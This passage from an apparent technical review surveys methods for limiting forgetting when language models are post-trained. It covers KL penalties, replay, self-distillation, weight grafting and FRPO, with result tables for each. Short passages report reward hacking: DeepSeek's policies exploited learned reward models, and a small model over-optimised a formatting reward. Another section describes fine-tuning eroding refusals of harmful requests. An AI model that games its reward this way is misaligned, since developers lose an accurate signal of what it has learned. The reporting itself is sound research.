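They conclude that the penalty consistently reduces learning without consistently improving final accuracy. They report no run with the penalty for the 8-billion-parameter model, so this conclusion is based on two sizes, and final accuracy rose at one and fell at the other. They also write that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting, but in their results it cut forgetting by more than four points at both sizes, measured in the usual way as the drop from accuracy just after training to final accuracy. On the 2B model it reduced learning by even more, so final accuracy still fell.

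Navigation accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two sizes. On the 4B model, final navigation accuracy was 32.7% with the penalty and 15.3% without it. On the 2B model, it was 4.4% with the penalty and 17.1% without it. Averaged over the other four tasks, the penalty raised final accuracy by less than one point at either size. Navigation is an unusually sensitive test because an answer counts only if every step of the route is right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step route 60% of the time, and lowering the per-step rate to 90% reduces that to 35%.

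The penalty may have hurt the 2B model more because that model was worse at the task to begin with. Before training, it solved 1.7% of the navigation problems, compared with 20.8% for the 4B model. A model that almost never produces a correct route has to move a long way from its reference to learn the task, and the penalty grows with that distance. Just after training on navigation, the 2B model reached 54.8% without the penalty but only 25.9% with it.

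Luo and colleagues think the results were weak because the penalty was computed on prompts from the current task instead of earlier ones. They also say that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's low forgetting partly to KL regularisation, but Shenfeld's group used no KL penalty in its language-model runs.

### Protecting the weights that moved most

Luo and colleagues propose a weight penalty instead, in a method called continual policy optimization (CPO). It builds on GSPO, the relative of GRPO that they found forgets substantially, and adds three steps:

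1. After each task, find the weights that moved most during that task. In each weight matrix of the 4B model, these are the top 2.5%.
2. Add them to a list of protected weights, which grows from task to task.
3. During the next task, add to the loss λ times the average absolute movement of the protected weights since the previous task ended.

They derive the method from the Fisher approximation to the KL on old tasks. Estimating each weight's Fisher value (its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix) takes extra computation, so they use the weight's movement instead. A weight that strongly affects the model's outputs tends to receive large gradients and therefore to move far. They prove that a weight's expected squared movement equals its Fisher value times a factor that differs between weights, so ranking weights by movement works if this factor doesn't vary too much.

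The table gives results for the 4B model, including two altered versions of the method.

| Method | Just after training on each task (%) | After the last task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 |
| CPO with randomly chosen weights | 69.22 | 56.15 |
| CPO with squared movement | 69.68 | 57.36 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 |

CPO prevented most of the forgetting and barely reduced learning. It also had the highest final accuracy at the other two sizes, with 53.8% against 49.9% for GSPO on the 2B model and 67.5% against 55.6% on the 8B model. On outside tests of chart reading, visual mathematics and similar skills, the 4B model averaged 59.5% before training, 50.9% after GSPO and 64.3% after CPO. Luo and colleagues also measured drift on the old tasks directly and found much less with CPO than with GSPO.

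The altered versions only partly support the theory behind the method. Protecting randomly chosen weights achieved almost nothing, so the choice of weights matters. But the theory approximates the old-task KL as a sum of squares, and the version that penalised squared movement improved final accuracy by only 1.4 points. Most of the benefit came from replacing squares with absolute values, which holds most protected weights almost exactly still. A squared penalty allows many small changes, and Luo and colleagues suggest that these add up. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used the optimiser AdamW. AdamW rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, which weakens the link between gradient size and movement.

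The results do not allow a direct comparison of CPO with the KL penalty. Luo and colleagues added the KL penalty to GRPO but don't report GSPO with a KL penalty. Before any remedy, GRPO's final accuracy on the 4B model was already 7.5 points below GSPO's.

### Forgetting within a single run

A model can also forget parts of the task it is still being trained on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) study this in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, using GRPO runs on a fixed set of prompts. The effective training data still changes during a run, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled responses earn the same reward. The policy's current abilities therefore determine which prompts affect it. If the policy stops sampling a solution entirely, training can't bring that solution back.

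Average accuracy can hide such losses, so Shen and colleagues track the success rate on each test prompt and split the change into two parts. Attained gain is a prompt's best success rate so far minus its starting rate, and unrecovered loss is its best rate so far minus its current rate. Both are averaged over prompts, and the overall improvement is the gain minus the loss.

Suppose the success rate on one prompt goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, while on another it goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. Average accuracy rises at both steps, from 0.35 to 0.55 and then to 0.60, even though the attained gain is 0.4 and the unrecovered loss is 0.15, which cancels more than a third of the gain. Sampling noise inflates both measures, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Shen and colleagues therefore also computed a version that uses half of the responses to pick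 the best checkpoint and the other half to score it.

One experiment tested whether the changing data causes the losses by using better-than-average responses from GRPO runs for supervised training. One model saw the responses in their original order, and another saw the same responses shuffled. The original order gave a larger unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task. For a Llama model on coding, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The settings were also identical, so the order caused the difference.

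This complicates the on-policy explanation. As Chen and colleagues found, fresh responses seem to protect abilities outside the task. But the order in which a changing policy produces them makes the model lose some earlier solutions within the task.

### The KL penalty and replay

Shen and colleagues reduce these losses by storing every correct response that the policy finds and mixing some of them into later training, favouring prompts on which the policy recently did badly. This adds a training term that raises the probability of the stored responses, which is the same as reducing the forward KL from the stored responses to the policy. The term therefore resembles an output penalty, except that its reference is a growing set of the policy's own correct responses instead of a frozen model.

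The table gives two of their eight comparisons. Accuracy is for a single response, and coverage is the chance that at least one of 64 responses is correct. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Coverage | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Before training | 23.7 | 77.3 | | |
| | No remedy | 34.4 | 68.8 | 28.2 | 17.5 |
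| | Replay | 41.3 | 75.5 | 22.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | Before training | 32.2 | 84.8 | | |
| | No remedy | 63.0 | 70.3 | 38.7 | 7.9 |
| | Replay | 65.2 | 83.7 | 37.1 | 4.1 |

In mathematics, the 8B model lost more than half of what it had gained. Replay reduced the gain, but it reduced the later loss by twice as much. In coding, replay mainly kept coverage almost at its starting level. Replay gave higher coverage in all eight comparisons and higher accuracy in seven.

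Replay had its largest effect on a puzzle that asks the model to replace letters with digits in a sum. Without a remedy, training nearly stopped within 150 steps, because soon no prompt produced both right and wrong responses. Accuracy ended at 31.8%, compared with 58.6% with replay. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan calculate how replay prevents this kind of shortage of examples in their two-mode model. If the old behaviour makes up 1% of a policy's responses, 53% of batches of 64 contain no example of it. Replacing 5% of each batch with stored examples cuts that to 2%.

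Shen and colleagues then tried a KL penalty towards the starting model, with β set to 0.001 and to 0.01. In mathematics, both penalties lowered the attained gain and still left a larger unrecovered loss than replay did. Neither reached replay's accuracy or coverage. In coding, the stronger penalty kept most of the starting model's coverage and reduced the loss, but sharply limited the gain.

They attribute the difference to what the starting models could already do. On coding, the starting models could solve 81% to 86% of problems within 64 tries, so staying close to them preserved most of the solutions worth having. On mathematics, they could solve 60% to 77%, and more of the successes the policy could lose were new. A KL penalty doesn't protect new successes. If the starting model solves a problem 2% of the time and the policy has learned to solve it 90% of the time, the penalty pulls the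 policy back towards 2%. It also penalizes changes in how the policy words its wrong answers, which aren't worth preserving.

The KL penalty also did not reliably stabilize training. In mathematics, Shen and colleagues varied the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶. With neither the penalty nor replay, training collapsed at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and above. The penalty prevented collapse only some of the time, whereas training with replay stayed stable at every rate tested. With the penalty at 3 × 10⁻⁶, the model gained less and lost more than with replay at twice that rate.

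Replay had some advantage in this comparison because it trained on extra examples at every step. Shen and colleagues also tested only the kind of problem they trained on. Replaying correct answers to mathematics problems may not protect translation or safety behaviour, so a penalty towards the starting model might still be useful for those.

They also changed the advantage estimate on coding problems, comparing each reward with the prompt's last 64 or 128 rewards instead of the current group's average. This improved accuracy and kept more coverage than standard training, though it lost much more of it than replay did. This gives some support to the idea behind Lai and colleagues' account, that the choice of advantage estimate affects forgetting.

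### Why the results differ

The three comparisons of runs with and without a KL penalty differ in almost every respect.

| | Chen and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One task | Five tasks in turn | One task |
| Where they measured forgetting | Unrelated tasks | Earlier tasks in the sequence | The same task |
| β | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.001 and 0.01 |
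| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ for small models, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for large | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Mostly 10⁻⁶, with a sweep in mathematics |
| Forgetting without a penalty | Mostly close to zero | About 11 points | Up to 17.5 points |
| Effect of the penalty | Little, with one exception | Less forgetting and less learning | Less learning; less forgetting in some cases |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies saw different amounts of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found almost none in most of their runs, so a penalty had little to improve, while Luo and colleagues found a lot, which the penalty reduced. Training on several tasks in turn gives performance on the early ones more chances to drop, and Luo and colleagues chose tasks that were unfamiliar to their models. But a model can learn a lot without forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Llama gained 60 points on arithmetic puzzles without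 losing anything on other tasks.

The effect of a KL penalty also depends on what the reference model could already do. The penalty is best suited to preserving existing abilities, and in Chen and colleagues' tests the starting model had all the abilities at risk. Many of the abilities in Shen and colleagues' runs were new, so the penalty worked against learning them.

The β values in the table are a poor guide to how strongly each penalty constrained the policy, because how far a policy moves also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Chen and colleagues and Luo and colleagues each compared a single positive β with zero, so the loss of learning on Luo and colleagues' 2B model may mean only that β = 0.04 was too strong for that model. The penalty may also have reduced forgetting only by making the models learn less, as stopping early would. Distinguishing these explanations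 would require a sweep over β on a sequence of tasks, comparing penalised and unpenalised runs at equal new-task accuracy.

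## Experiments that distil a language model towards its earlier self

Supervised fine-tuning tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but developers whose new material is a set of documents or worked examples often have no reward to train on. Several groups have therefore returned to the idea behind Learning without Forgetting and trained language models on new material while matching them to their own earlier outputs. The simpler design adds a penalty to the usual loss for diverging from a frozen copy of the earlier model. The other design gives a copy of the model the new material in its prompt and trains the model to match that copy's outputs without the material in its own prompt.

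### A KL penalty on the new text

With a KL penalty, the supervised fine-tuning loss at one token is

loss = − log q(y) + λ KL(p || q)

where y is the token in the example, p is the frozen model's distribution over next tokens and q is the new model's. Unlike the image classifiers in Learning without Forgetting, a language model has no separate outputs for new material, so the two terms compete. The loss is lowest when

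q(y) = (1 + λ p(y)) / (1 + λ)

and the other tokens keep their old proportions. If the frozen model gives the example token a probability of 0.01, the best new probability is 0.91 at λ = 0.1, 0.77 at λ = 0.3 and 0.51 at λ = 1.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried penalty strengths (λ) from 0.1 to 1 while teaching Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers to questions about recent news. At 0.1 the model learned about as well as without a penalty, and from 0.3 upwards it learned much less. The formula explains only part of this, because under it the correct token would still be the most probable whenever λ is below 1. The penalty probably also slowed training. They did not report how much the model forgot in these runs.

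Padmanabhan and colleagues measured how much models learned and how much they forgot, with a penalty strength of 0.1. In the table, the gain is the rise in accuracy on questions about 5,000 invented news stories, and the loss is the average fall in instruction following, mathematics and coding, both in percentage points. The first two methods use the learning rate at which each model learned the most. The last method uses no penalty and a learning rate chosen to limit forgetting.

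| Model | No penalty: gain | Loss | KL penalty: gain | Loss | Retuned learning rate: gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18.2 | 12.2 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.4 | 16.5 | 24.6 | 12.3 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.1 | 9.2 | 14.5 | 7.1 | 16.3 | 1.1 |

In the smallest model, the penalty prevented most of the forgetting but reduced the gain by 40%. In Llama, it prevented none of the forgetting. Retuning the learning rate reduced forgetting more than the penalty did in all four models, and gave a larger gain in three. The comparison is somewhat biased towards retuning, because the researchers used the old-task scores to choose the learning rate but tried only one penalty strength.

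Results on biomedical documents were just as uneven. For the 7B Qwen2.5 model, the penalty cut average forgetting from 8.4 points to 2.6 without reducing the gain. For the 3B model, it removed the whole gain, and forgetting rose slightly. The biomedical test has only 209 questions, so differences of a few points there could be noise.

### A penalty on general prompts

In these experiments, the penalty compared the models on the new text itself. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a method from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that uses general-purpose prompts instead. The model first goes through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It then responds to the general-purpose prompts and learns to match the original model's probabilities on those responses.

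The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Old" is the average accuracy on six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. All values are percentages.

| Training | Chemistry: new | Old | Tool use: new | Old | Medicine: new | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
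| The same, then distillation on general prompts | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |

The extra stage recovered between 45% and 81% of the lost accuracy and changed new-task accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Penalising the old input in the linear example had a similar effect. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the choice of prompts, because the distillation also came after the fine-tuning and used the model's own responses.

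### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave as though its prompt still contained text that has been removed. The teacher is a copy of the model that sees the text, and the student is the model that does not. Padmanabhan and colleagues trace the method to work from 2021 and 2022, in which researchers used it to build fixed instructions and reasoning steps into a model.

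Suppose a document about a festival's move from Rome to Lima contains the sentence "It opens in Lima". The table gives made-up probabilities for two points in that sentence.

| Choice of next word | Without the document | Teacher, with the document | Supervised fine-tuning target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "opens" or "starts" | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1, 0 |
| "Rome" or "Lima" | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0, 1 |

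The document doesn't affect the choice of verb, so the teacher's probabilities for the verb are the model's own earlier ones, and matching them works as an output penalty. For the city, the same loss trains the model on the new fact. Supervised fine-tuning, besides teaching the fact, would push the model towards always writing "opens", which is unrelated to the fact.

Padmanabhan and colleagues apply this to raw documents in a method called Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC):

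1. Pick several sentences at random from a document.
2. Give a frozen copy of the model each sentence together with everything before it in the document, and record its probabilities for the tokens of that sentence.
3. Give the student the sentence alone.
4. Minimise the forward KL from the teacher's probabilities to the student's.

Neither model has to generate text, so each document takes one pass through the teacher and one through the student. With the learning rate chosen to limit forgetting, DiSC raised the four models' scores on the invented news stories by 16 to 29 points and lowered their average scores in instruction following, mathematics and coding by 0.7 to 4.0 points. Ordinary fine-tuning with a retuned learning rate raised scores on the stories by 12 to 21 points and lowered the average on the other tasks by 1.1 to 1.8. DiSC's main advantage over well-tuned fine-tuning was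 therefore that the models learned more.

Zhu and colleagues found the same for Gold-Conditioned Distillation, their version for question-and-answer data. The teacher model's prompt includes the example answer, and the method compares the teacher with the student along that answer. After training on tool use, four models scored 1 to 8 points higher on the new task with this method than with supervised fine-tuning, but at most 0.8 points higher on old benchmarks.

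Their measurements in one model suggest why retention improved so little. At points where the teacher gave the example token a probability of 0.85 or less, the original model had put 88% of its probability on its five most likely tokens. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the probability on those same tokens to 5%, and Gold-Conditioned Distillation reduced it to 10%. The distilled model therefore kept twice as much of the original behaviour as the fine-tuned one, but still only a small part of it.

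### On-policy self-distillation

Both of these methods compare the models on text that someone else wrote. Shenfeld and colleagues compare them on the student's own responses, because training on a model's own outputs seems to reduce forgetting. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), works as follows:

1. The student answers a question.
2. The teacher, a copy of the model, sees the question, an expert's answer and an instruction to write a response of its own.
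3. At each token of the student's response, the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In the main version, the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, because a frozen teacher gave stable training but worse results. The derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice.

The method needs a teacher that can use the expert's answer without just copying it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tool-use training examples on its own and 100% with an expert answer in its prompt. This teacher, which serves as the training target, also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained with supervised fine-tuning did, with a reverse KL of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26.

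SDFT reached 70.2% on chemistry, 70.6% on tool use and 40.2% on medicine, 4 to 7 points above supervised fine-tuning. Average accuracy on the old benchmarks fell by 1.0 point after training on chemistry and by 0.1 after each of the other tasks. A model trained with SDFT on all three tasks in turn kept its earlier skills, whereas one trained with supervised fine-tuning lost each skill once training on the next task began.

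The size of the retention advantage depends on the baseline. Shenfeld and colleagues reported each method's run with the best new-task accuracy, and Padmanabhan and colleagues' results show that such runs can forget far more than slightly gentler ones. However, Shenfeld and colleagues also plotted performance on old tasks against performance on the new task for many trained models, and SDFT had the best trade-off on all three new tasks.

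Training with SDFT took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. SDFT also depends on how well the model can learn from its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a 3B model did worse with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning, while a 14B model did 7 points better.

### Facts that are entirely new

A model cannot learn much from its own responses if they are all wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking models about news from after their training. At first, the models almost never answered these questions correctly. "Old" is the average of five general benchmarks, and all values are percentages.

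| Training | Qwen2.5 3B: new | Old | Qwen3 4B: new | Old | Llama 3.1 8B: new | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 64.4 | 1.0 | 62.0 | 0.3 | 66.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.8 | 57.4 | 35.5 | 54.7 | 48.3 | 60.5 |
| SDFT | 10.3 | 59.7 | 7.8 | 57.6 | 5.8 | 65.1 |
| Gold-Conditioned Distillation | 38.0 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 45.8 | 61.9 |

The model trained with SDFT forgot the least, mostly because it learned so little. Zhu and colleagues explain that when the student starts a wrong answer, the teacher predicts how that answer continues, so the student learns little about the correct one.

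Shenfeld and colleagues had reported the opposite. After SDFT on facts about natural disasters of 2025, their 7B model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. Their teacher was given both the source article and the answer, and results were much worse when it was given only one of them. Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher only the answer. They also used the same learning rate for every method, which may have suited SDFT badly. On tool use, their SDFT run lowered Llama's accuracy from 52.6% to 35.1%.

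Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,125 facts about an invented world. With self-distillation, the model kept nearly all of its mathematical ability but learned fewer facts than with supervised fine-tuning. It learned much more with forward KL than with reverse KL, and the gradients given earlier explain why. If the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001, the gradient raising that answer's score has size 0.99 under forward KL and 0.01 under reverse KL. Reverse KL's small gradient on new outputs helps retention but prevents the model from learning an answer it almost never gives.

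### When a denser signal makes forgetting worse

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO give one reward for a whole response, whereas self-distillation gives a target at every token. Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with SDPO, a self-distillation method whose teacher sees correct solutions or feedback. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn.

SDPO learned faster. With a teacher whose weights stayed fixed, it scored 56.4% on competition mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO, and 65.7% on science after the second, compared with GRPO's 56.4%. But by the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score had fallen to 9.9%, from the original model's 48.9%. GRPO ended above the original model in every category.

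Adding targets on the model's reasoning steps, as well as on its answers, helped when the training task was tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, but hurt when the task was mathematics or science. Wang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning contains many habits and mistakes that have little to do with the final answer, and that a target at every token teaches the model those too. This may help to reconcile their results with SDFT's success on three tasks in turn, since two of those tasks were tool use and multiple-choice chemistry.

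They also prove that matching a teacher with extra information usually requires more drift than the task does. In the earlier example with three responses, the original model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only B and C are correct. Suppose the teacher has been given solution C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Reverse KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest policy that is right 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
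| Teacher that has seen C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.40 |

Both policies are right equally often, but the teacher favours the solution it has seen. The excess of 0.61 nats is exactly the KL from the teacher to the nearest policy. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the teacher drifts less than a model after supervised fine-tuning. The theorem is consistent with this finding, because the teacher can drift less than that model and still drift more than necessary. The theorem is about drift, and does not prove that the excess causes forgetting.

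### Merging weights instead

A much simpler remedy is to fine-tune normally and then undo part of the weight change. This is a form of model merging, since it produces a weighted average of the old and new weights. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on hard mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 16 attempts each. Before merging, neither supervised fine-tuning nor self-distillation beat the original model. Merging each trained model with the original improved both, and self-distillation lost its advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

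Their full method, which they call grafting, has four steps:

1. Take an earlier checkpoint of the model, from before post-training, and fine-tune it on the new data.
2. Subtract the checkpoint's original weights from the result to get the weight change.
3. Optionally, remove the small part of the change, at most 1%, that would most alter the current model's outputs on old tasks.
4. Multiply what remains by a number between 0 and 1 and add it to the current model.

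The third step uses the Fisher approximation to the forward KL on old-task inputs, so grafting still limits output drift on those inputs, but it does so after training.

Grafting combined new and old performance better than self-distillation did, whether the training data were mathematics solutions from a stronger model, solutions the model had found itself, or the invented facts. It also trained about ten times as fast, because generating responses takes up roughly 90% of self-distillation's time. Wang and colleagues' results also favour merging. When they halved the weight change from SDPO's mathematics training, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original model's 62.9%.

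However, Wu and colleagues tested retention only on three mathematics competitions. In the mathematics experiments, these were close to the new task, so a higher score may reflect transfer as much as retention. In the experiment with invented facts, the training data for every method also included 1,533 worked mathematics solutions, which alone could have protected mathematical ability. Grafting also requires an earlier checkpoint, which many developers of open models do not release.

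### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought in which they check and correct themselves before answering. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models with a self-teacher that saw full solutions to mathematics problems. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell for all five models, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

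They used a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, to find out whether the method or the extra information was to blame. The student was Qwen3-1.7B.

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2 |
| Larger model, same prompt as the student | 39.2 |
| Larger model that sees the solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student that sees the solution | 30.8 |

Distillation from the larger teacher helped only when that teacher was not shown the solution. Seeing the solution makes a teacher give low probabilities to words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", even in responses where those words lead to the correct answer. After training with the larger teacher that saw solutions, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9. Models trained with self-teachers did as well as before or better when they had to answer briefly, but lost accuracy when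 they could think for longer.

Kaur and colleagues do not claim that losing these words caused the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell less when the self-teacher was given only the final answer, and Qwen3-4B lost almost no accuracy when the researchers switched off its chain of thought during training.

The damage does not always occur. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions whose example answers contained no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, whereas SDFT raised it to 43.7% and shortened its responses by 9%. They tested that model only on medicine, so it may still have become worse at mathematics.

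These results show a weakness in using a single loss both to teach the model something new and to keep it close to its earlier behaviour. The teacher matches that earlier behaviour only where the extra information makes no difference. If seeing the solution changes how the teacher reasons, the student learns to reason that way too, even though it will not be given the solution.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

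Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as school mathematics, can make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests. An output penalty might prevent this, but the self-distillation studies above did not measure refusals. The bounds given earlier imply that a penalty reliably protects refusals only if its inputs include requests the model should refuse. A developer could therefore add such requests to the general prompts in the Thinking Machines method and use the original model's refusals as the target.

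A less demanding option is to penalise changes only in the first few tokens of a response, since a refusal usually starts there. The model could still learn freely in the rest of the response, but the penalty would do little for a response that begins acceptably and should stop later. This option would still need suitable prompts, and the self-distillation studies did not test it either. Shenfeld and colleagues even suggest the reverse for SDFT, leaving the first few tokens out of the loss so that the student doesn't learn to open with phrases like "Based on the text".

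The available evidence on refusals is about how models drift from their starting point and how to prepare them for that drift. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* fine-tuned five safety-trained models on school mathematics with a range of settings. Safety scores fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, and fell less in larger models. This makes it plausible that limiting drift would help preserve safety, but none of these runs used a penalty to limit it.

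The paper's own method, FRPO, works before the fine-tuning begins. A developer who releases a model cannot make later users add a penalty, so FRPO trains the model to keep its reward under any later change within a given KL. This amounts to replacing the average reward in reinforcement learning with

− c log( average of exp( −r / c ) )

where r is the reward of a response and c is a constant that the developer chooses. The smaller c is, the more low rewards count. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 in 80% of its responses and 0 in the rest. Their average rewards are equal, but at c = 0.2 the formula gives 0.80 for the consistent policy and 0.32 for the other. A small drift could make the second policy's bad responses much more common, whereas the first has none to amplify.

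The researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or GRPO. Refusals were similar at first, but after ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. The Mistral models scored 56.2% on the mathematics task with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, so the difference in refusals was not simply due to the FRPO models learning less. The Mistral model trained with FRPO still became less safe during mathematics training, though more slowly than with GRPO.

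FRPO also protected mathematical ability, which is unrelated to safety. The GRPO and FRPO versions of a Qwen model both scored 73.0% on a mathematics test before they were trained on code. Afterwards, the GRPO version scored 42.3% and the FRPO version 64.5%, with almost identical coding scores. The 64.5% was the best result from seven values of c, but FRPO also retained more mathematical ability than GRPO at the other six.

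## Training recipes that move or drop the reference

A KL penalty usually compares the policy with a reference model, the model from before reinforcement learning. This works less well when training is meant to change the model a lot, as with reasoning models, which learn to write chains of thought thousands of tokens long. Some published recipes for these models drop the penalty, while others keep it but periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy.

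### Recipes that drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but the team considered this restriction unnecessary for a model learning long chains of thought, which can move far from that point anyway. They trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters on 17,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from near zero to 50%.

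This is a good argument against a strong penalty, but some of the model's movement away from the reference may be more than the task requires.

DAPO still limits each step, using a rule adapted from PPO. Training stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.28 times its value under the policy that generated the batch. The usual limit is 1.2, which DAPO raised because it held back rare tokens. The limit resets with every batch, so it doesn't restrict total drift. A token that rose by 28% in each of 18 batches would go from a probability of 1% to 85%.

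Other developers have dropped the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long responses, follows DAPO in dropping it. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were also trained without it, while Kimi K2's developers kept it for training stability. In 2026, Shen and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty as their standard method. However, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with methods from 2025, describes most papers as including the penalty.

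### Why checkable answers weaken the case for a penalty

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the KL penalty in RLHF is usually meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. A program that compares the final answer with a known solution is harder to exploit, because it works equally well no matter how unusual the reasoning is.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, partly because DeepSeek had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large-scale training. The final stage of training also used reward models to judge helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because DeepSeek had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

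A rule can also be a poor measure of what developers want. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, a response could earn up to 2 points for correctness and 3 for formatting. Without regularisation, the smallest model optimised too much for formatting, which hurt its accuracy. A KL penalty lowered that model's accuracy further.

The penalty is more useful when the reward is the model's own certainty, which training can raise without making the model more accurate. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared β = 0 with β = 0.005 for such rewards. The penalty slowed both the growth in certainty and the loss of variety in a 7-billion-parameter coding model, and moderately reduced training collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

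Even with a learned reward, training does not always require a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues train without one, using a robust method that adjusts the reward to allow for possible errors in it. They use the KL only to measure drift, which helps them set how large an error the method allows for.

Checking answers with a program removes one reason for the penalty, but the program checks only the answer, so the penalty can still help preserve other qualities of the model. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that training without a penalty improved mathematics scores more, but that a reverse KL penalty preserved factual accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The paper attributes the smaller mathematics gains to tokens that the reference almost never uses, on which the penalty can grow without limit and outweigh the reward. That explanation fits a penalty based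 on the log-ratio, but with the k3 loss common in GRPO, the downward push on an overused token never exceeds β.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β = 0, the objective doesn't include the original model, so it doesn't prevent forgetting. Any tendency to stay near that model must then come from training on the policy's own responses.

### Recipes that replace the reference

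DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, using a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. It used the same settings for the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so its reference changed about 25 times. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This penalty was very weak. At β = 0.001, the 1.20 nats of KL divergence needed to go from 30% to 100% correct would reduce the reward, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.0012. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards.

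Despite the KL penalty, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought and performed poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To address these problems in DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. It also added another round of supervised fine-tuning that included non-reasoning data.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a KL penalty preserved the policy's variety more reliably than DAPO's techniques or a higher sampling temperature did. But as training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser, which clears its running averages of past gradients. The survey describes the same technique in ProRL, a closely related recipe for prolonged training, where a fixed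 reference would otherwise stall learning after a few hundred steps.

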